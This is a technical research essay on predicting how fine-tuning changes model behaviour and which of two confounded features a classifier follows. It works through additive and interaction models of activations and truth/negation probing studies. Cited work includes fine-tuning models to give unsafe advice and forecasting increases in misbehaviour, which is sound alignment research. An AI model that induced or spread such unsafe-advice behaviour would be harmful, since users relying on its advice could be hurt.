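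*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given kind of misbehaviour. In its best method, a language model reads the training data and rates how strongly the data encourage misbehaviour. The method then combines these ratings with the target model's behaviour before fine-tuning and how often each kind of misbehaviour usually occurs. On new models and datasets, its AUROC was 0.80. The target model's prior behaviour was useless on its own, with an AUROC of 0.41. The method uses no activations, but the paper describes concurrent work that does. That work averages a model's representations of the candidate training data and adds the average to the activations of the model that has not been fine-tuned, to see how its behaviour changes.

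Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other 23. They compared several ways of predicting these side effects:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured effect |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A prompt telling the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
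| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to about 0.35 |
| Predictions by the model itself | 0.24 |

The results of fine-tuning other models were the best predictor of how a given model would turn out after fine-tuning. In the feature-strength study, rankings from fine-tuned models also carried over fairly well to other models. For now, a developer who wants to know which feature a large model will follow may learn more from fine-tuning a small model than from measuring the large model's activations.

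A result in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about activations. The researchers fine-tuned models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates fell close to a straight line, and its slope was usually lower when they trained only the later layers. They then tried to produce the same behaviour by taking the average activation for unsafe replies, subtracting the average for safe ones, and adding the difference to a single layer of the original model. With this method, the slope did not fall with depth. Changing a layer's activations this way therefore doesn't show what fine-tuning that layer would do.

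Another difference is that a trait forecast estimates how far a trait will move, and several traits can move at once. A forecast about confounded features predicts which of two features, both present in the training data, will determine the classifier's label when they conflict.

The additive model shows why a method built for traits may not help with that choice. The natural way to apply it would be to measure how far the two training classes differ along each feature's direction. The class averages differ by 2(*u* + *v*), where *u* and *v* are the two features' vectors. If the angle between them is *θ*, the difference along A's direction exceeds the difference along B's by

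2(‖*u*‖ − ‖*v*‖)(1 − cos *θ*).

This is positive whenever A has the larger activation size, unless the directions are identical. The method would therefore always pick the same winner as activation size, and it would underrate the same triggers on passage averages.

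## Why the two held-out cells differ, and why this has not been predicted

Even a perfect forecast of the margin would not show how the classifier's commitment is split between the two held-out cells. The feature-strength study tested whether the two features' strengths and their overlap in activation space could predict in which cell the classifier would follow the winning feature more decisively. Neither did. The gap between the cells had a median of 1.3 nats and a mean of 1.8 nats.

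The paper covers this result in only a few sentences, without coefficients or a description of the test. It isn't clear whether the figures cover probes, fine-tuned models or both, or how much the gap varies between training runs. A reader therefore can't tell whether the relationship is close to zero or the test was too weak to detect a moderate one. The paper lists the cause of the differences among its unresolved questions.

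### When the gap matters

In most contests, a gap of this size makes little practical difference. Each row below shows two commitments that are 1.3 nats apart:

| Margin | Commitments to the winner | Probabilities of the winner's label |
|---|---|---|
| 5.65 nats | 5.0 and 6.3 nats | 99.3% and 99.8% |
| 0.85 nats | 0.2 and 1.5 nats | 55% and 82% |
| 0.35 nats | −0.3 and 1.0 nats | 43% and 73% |

The losing feature determines the label in one of the cells only if the margin is smaller than half the gap, and half the median gap is 0.65 nats. Decisive contests have margins of at least 5 nats, so the gap matters mainly in near-ties. It also matters for a monitor that screens millions of inputs and needs error rates far below 1%, because a gap of 1.3 nats multiplies the odds of the losing feature's label by 3.7, however large the margin is.

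Some differences are larger. In the contest between emotional tone and lying, the classifier labelled an emotional, truthful passage "emotional" at 10.4 nats, compared with 5.6 nats for "not emotional" on the flat, false passage about ocean tides. In a contest between first-person voice and lying, the figures were 8.8 and 8.0. These figures come from individual passages rather than cell averages, so peculiarities of the passages could explain the differences.

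### What strengths and overlap leave out

The features' strengths and overlap don't determine which held-out cell will show the stronger commitment. Suppose the features are language and code, and we count Spanish as having the first and code as having the second. The held-out cell with the first feature but not the second is then Spanish prose. We could equally count English and prose as having the features, which would make that cell English code. Both strengths would stay the same, and so would the cosine, because both directions would flip.

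A formula that uses only the strengths and the cosine must give the same answer under both conventions, so it would predict Spanish prose under one and English code under the other, even though the classifier is the same. Such a formula could work only if the naming carried information, for example if researchers always listed the rarer value first. This argument applies to fine-tuned models as well as probes. Strengths or overlap might still predict the size of the gap.

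For linear probes, the additive model leads to the stronger conclusion that the gap is zero whatever the weights, strengths and overlap, provided the probe's threshold lies midway between the two training averages. Let *w* be the probe's weights. The average passage with A but not B scores *w* · (*u* − *v*), and the average passage with B but not A scores −*w* · (*u* − *v*). In the cell without A, following A means giving label Y, so a negative score counts as commitment to A. The commitment to A is therefore the same in both cells.

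A real gap must come from something this model omits. Two candidates are a shifted threshold and an interaction between the features. Their effects, worked out below, are derived from the model and are not findings of the study.

### Adding an interaction

Two features interact if the effect of one on the activations depends on the other. To represent this, add a vector *t* to the average activations when A and B agree (both present or both absent) and subtract it when they differ:

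| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| **With A** | *μ* + *u* + *v* + *t* | *μ* + *u* − *v* − *t* |
| **Without A** | *μ* − *u* + *v* − *t* | *μ* − *u* − *v* + *t* |

On the diagonal, the features agree in both training cells. The difference between the training averages is still 2(*u* + *v*), so the simplest probe points in the same direction as before, but its threshold now lies at *μ* + *t*. Every held-out passage is shifted by −2*t* relative to that threshold. This shift pushes both held-out cells towards the same label, which strengthens the commitment to A in one cell and weakens it in the other:

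- A without B: ‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖² − 2(*u* + *v*) · *t*
- B without A: ‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖² + 2(*u* + *v*) · *t*

The average is unchanged, and the gap between the two cells is 4(*u* + *v*) · *t*. With the earlier lengths of 3 and 2, the margin is 5, so if (*u* + *v*) · *t* is 0.5, the cells score 4 and 6.

Even a small interaction can produce a gap like those in the study. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular and the average training passage gets 10 nats, scores of 4 and 6 become 3.1 and 4.6 nats, a gap of 1.5. In this example, the part of *t* along the probe's direction has length 0.14, compared with 3 for *u* and 2 for *v*.

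The lengths of *u* and *v* and the angle between them don't determine (*u* + *v*) · *t*. Two pairs of features could have the same strengths and overlap but opposite interactions, and therefore opposite gaps. An interaction perpendicular to *u* + *v* would produce no gap, even if it were large. On the antidiagonal, the gap becomes 4(*u* − *v*) · *t*, so reversing the pairing can change the gap even when the winner and the margin stay the same.

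### A shifted threshold

Like the interaction, a general lean towards one label changes the gap but not the margin. In the example, a lean of 1 towards X would cancel the interaction, leaving both cells at 5. A lean of 1 towards Y would widen the gap, leaving the cells at 3 and 7.

Such shifts are possible in the 2026 study because the author matched passage length only in the held-out cells. A classifier that learned to use length would lean towards the same label in both cells, unless the matched length was midway between those of the two training classes.

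A fine-tuned model could also be biased toward answering with one letter. Researchers could isolate this bias by training twice on the same passages, with the labels exchanged the second time. The exchange would reverse the part of the gap that comes from the letter and leave the part that comes from the interaction unchanged.

### Do language models represent interactions?

If *t* is not zero, a linear probe may be able to detect the exclusive or (XOR) of features A and B, which is true when exactly one of them is present. Without an interaction, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four cells correctly, which gives 75% accuracy when the cells are equally common.

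The best-documented case combines negation with a factual claim. The truth of a sentence such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" depends on the interaction between whether it names the right country and whether it contains "not", since neither determines the answer alone. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined all four combinations in Llama-2-7b and found separate directions for the truth of the sentence, for whether it named the right country, and for negation.

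The result confirms that the model represents this interaction. But the method always returns perpendicular directions, so finding that these three are perpendicular doesn't show how far the model's direction for the interaction points along the other two features. The gap between the two held-out cells depends on that overlap.

We can estimate the size of the interaction from Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), an independent study that has not been peer reviewed. Vicidomini used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model close in size to the one in the feature-strength study, and measured how its activations move from false to true, separately for affirmative and negated sentences. Changing a wrong country to the right one makes an affirmative sentence true but a negated one false, so without an interaction the two movements would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. The measured cosine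 was −0.415.

Let *u* now be the effect of naming the right country. The movements are then 2(*t* + *u*) and 2(*t* − *u*), and the cosine of −0.415 between them implies that *t* is shorter than *u* but at least 64% as long. The interaction is therefore too large to treat as a small correction to the additive model.

The relative strength of the two features also changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared a direction for truth with one whose relation to truth reverses under negation. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the truth direction explained about 10% of the variance related to truth, and the reversing direction about 38%. In layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the truth direction dominated. Probes trained on affirmative sentences in layers 4 to 10 classified almost all negated ones incorrectly. A forecast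 of the gap between the held-out cells would therefore have to use the same layer as the probe.

The kind of text also matters. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found in *Truth is Universal* that true and false numerical comparisons separated only along the general truth direction, not along the direction that reverses under negation. So measurements on statements about cities might not carry over even to other simple factual statements.

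Combining negation with facts is obviously useful for modeling language. The list of 37 features includes false claims and heavy negation, so that pair would be a natural place to look for a large gap. But these results are little evidence that unrelated features, such as leetspeak and harmful advice, interact.

### The dispute over arbitrary pairs

In 2024, a researcher tried to refute another researcher's claim that language models linearly represent XORs even without an obvious use for them, but found evidence for it instead. The researcher put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about cities, some of them negated, and trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. The probes could detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not", meaning whether exactly one of them was present, almost perfectly. This still worked after the researcher subtracted the average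 activation of negated statements from the negated ones, and that of unnegated statements from the unnegated ones, which made negation itself undetectable. We would expect this if the activations contain an interaction. The researcher also ran tests on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and the results made the researcher doubt that random structure was the explanation.

The experiment was informal, and another researcher had less success reproducing it in a different model, combining the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probe accuracy was above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR, and a probe could reach 75% without any interaction between the features.

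Researchers also disagreed about why a model would represent such combinations. It might compute many of them early, before it is clear which will be useful. Or they might be by-products of using the same attention heads or neurons to compute both features, so that the presence of B slightly changes how the model represents A.

A toy model supports the by-product explanation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to detect, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both inputs were active. The neurons the networks developed for this task also made XOR linearly readable, although training never required it. In the worked example, reading out XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading out a single input does. Newgas concludes that a probe with a typical penalty on large weights would favour the single input.

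The cell gap depends on the interaction's size and direction, not on its cause. In the LLaMA-2-13B experiment, the interaction seems to have been small. Negation and the names were visible in the first three principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), while their XOR was visible only from the sixth onwards.

The transfer results also suggest that the interaction between truth and name was smaller than the effect of truth. A probe trained to detect truth on the "Alice" statements also worked well on the "Bob" statements. If the two effects had been equally large, accuracy would have dropped to chance, because (*u* + *t*) · (*u* − *t*) = ‖*u*‖² − ‖*t*‖² would be zero. Transfer from unnegated to negated statements was worse, as expected from the strong interaction between facts and negation.

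High accuracy on XOR also doesn't imply a large cell gap. A probe can detect a very short *t* if the activations vary little in its direction, and *t* may be nearly perpendicular to *u* + *v*. Nobody has reported *t* for the pairs in the feature-strength study.

### Presence and absence

The presence of a feature may be a stronger cue than its absence, though this hypothesis is untested. A planted word such as "walnut" is conspicuous, but most passages lack it, so a reader learns very little from its absence. A classifier that has learned to use the word might follow it decisively where it occurs and otherwise rely on the other feature.

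Detectors for true and false statements offer a loose analogy. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on average across 16 models, the directions probes use for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites. For the better of two kinds of probe, the directions measured 1.93 on a scale where 1 means opposite and 2 means perpendicular. But probe directions can differ from the way the activations move, and the comparison doesn't involve confounded features.

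A strong effect of presence isn't enough to produce a gap on its own. Suppose that class X contains happy passages with "walnut" and class Y contains sad passages without it. The word adds 8 nats to the log-odds for X when present and nothing when absent. A happy mood adds 3 nats and a sad one subtracts 3. Training would also produce a constant that makes the classifier equally confident about both classes. The table compares this case with one in which the word draws attention away from the rest of the passage, so that mood counts for only 1 nat when the word is present:

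| Effect of mood | Constant | Confidence in training | Commitment to the word: sad, with word | Commitment to the word: happy, without word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 nats | −4 | 7 nats | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| 1 nat with the word, 3 without | −3 | 6 nats | 4 nats | 0 nats |

In the first row, the constant absorbs the asymmetry between presence and absence, so there is no gap. In the second row, the word also weakens the effect of mood, and the gap is 4 nats. The hypothesis therefore depends on an interaction between the word and mood, which is most plausible for fine-tuned models because they can learn to attend to a planted word.

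It makes a prediction that the study's existing results could test. Seven of the nine triggers are marks that occupy a small part of the passage. When one of these marks is paired with a feature of the whole text, the classifier should be more committed to the mark in the cell where the mark occurs. If the mark loses, commitment to the winning feature should be weaker in that cell.

### What a decisive test would require

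A test of the interaction and threshold explanation could work as follows.

1. For each pair, average the original model's activations in all four cells. Add the averages for "both" and "neither", subtract the averages for "only A" and "only B", and divide by four. The result is *t*.
2. Train the classifier on the two confounded cells. Its average log-odds for X across these cells, with each cell weighted equally, estimates its general lean towards X.
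3. Use some of the pairs to fit how interactions and leans convert into nats, then predict the gap, including its sign, on the remaining pairs.
4. Repeat the training with several seeds and compare the prediction errors with the variation between seeds.

The passages used to estimate *t* must differ from those used to measure the gap. A linear probe's average log-odds in a cell equals its score for the cell's average activations, so a forecast that reused the same passages could succeed by arithmetic alone. The training passages should also match in length, so that length can't shift the threshold.

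Comparing seeds matters because much of the reported gap could be noise. If the true gap were always zero and training runs varied around it with a standard deviation of 1.9 nats, the median absolute gap would be 1.3 nats and the mean 1.5. The reported mean of 1.8 suggests a longer tail of large gaps, but such a tail could also arise if some pairs are noisier than others. A probe trained by logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so the right comparison for probes is between different samples of passages.

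Predicting the gap would also be less useful than predicting the margin. Thirty-seven strengths are enough to forecast the margins of 663 pairs, but each pair has its own interaction, so predicting 663 gaps could require 663 separate measurements. Separate collections of text might be enough to estimate *u* and *v*, but *t* appears only when both features vary in the same collection, so each measurement needs text from all four cells. Anyone who has that text could instead run the trained classifier on the two held-out cells and measure the gap directly.
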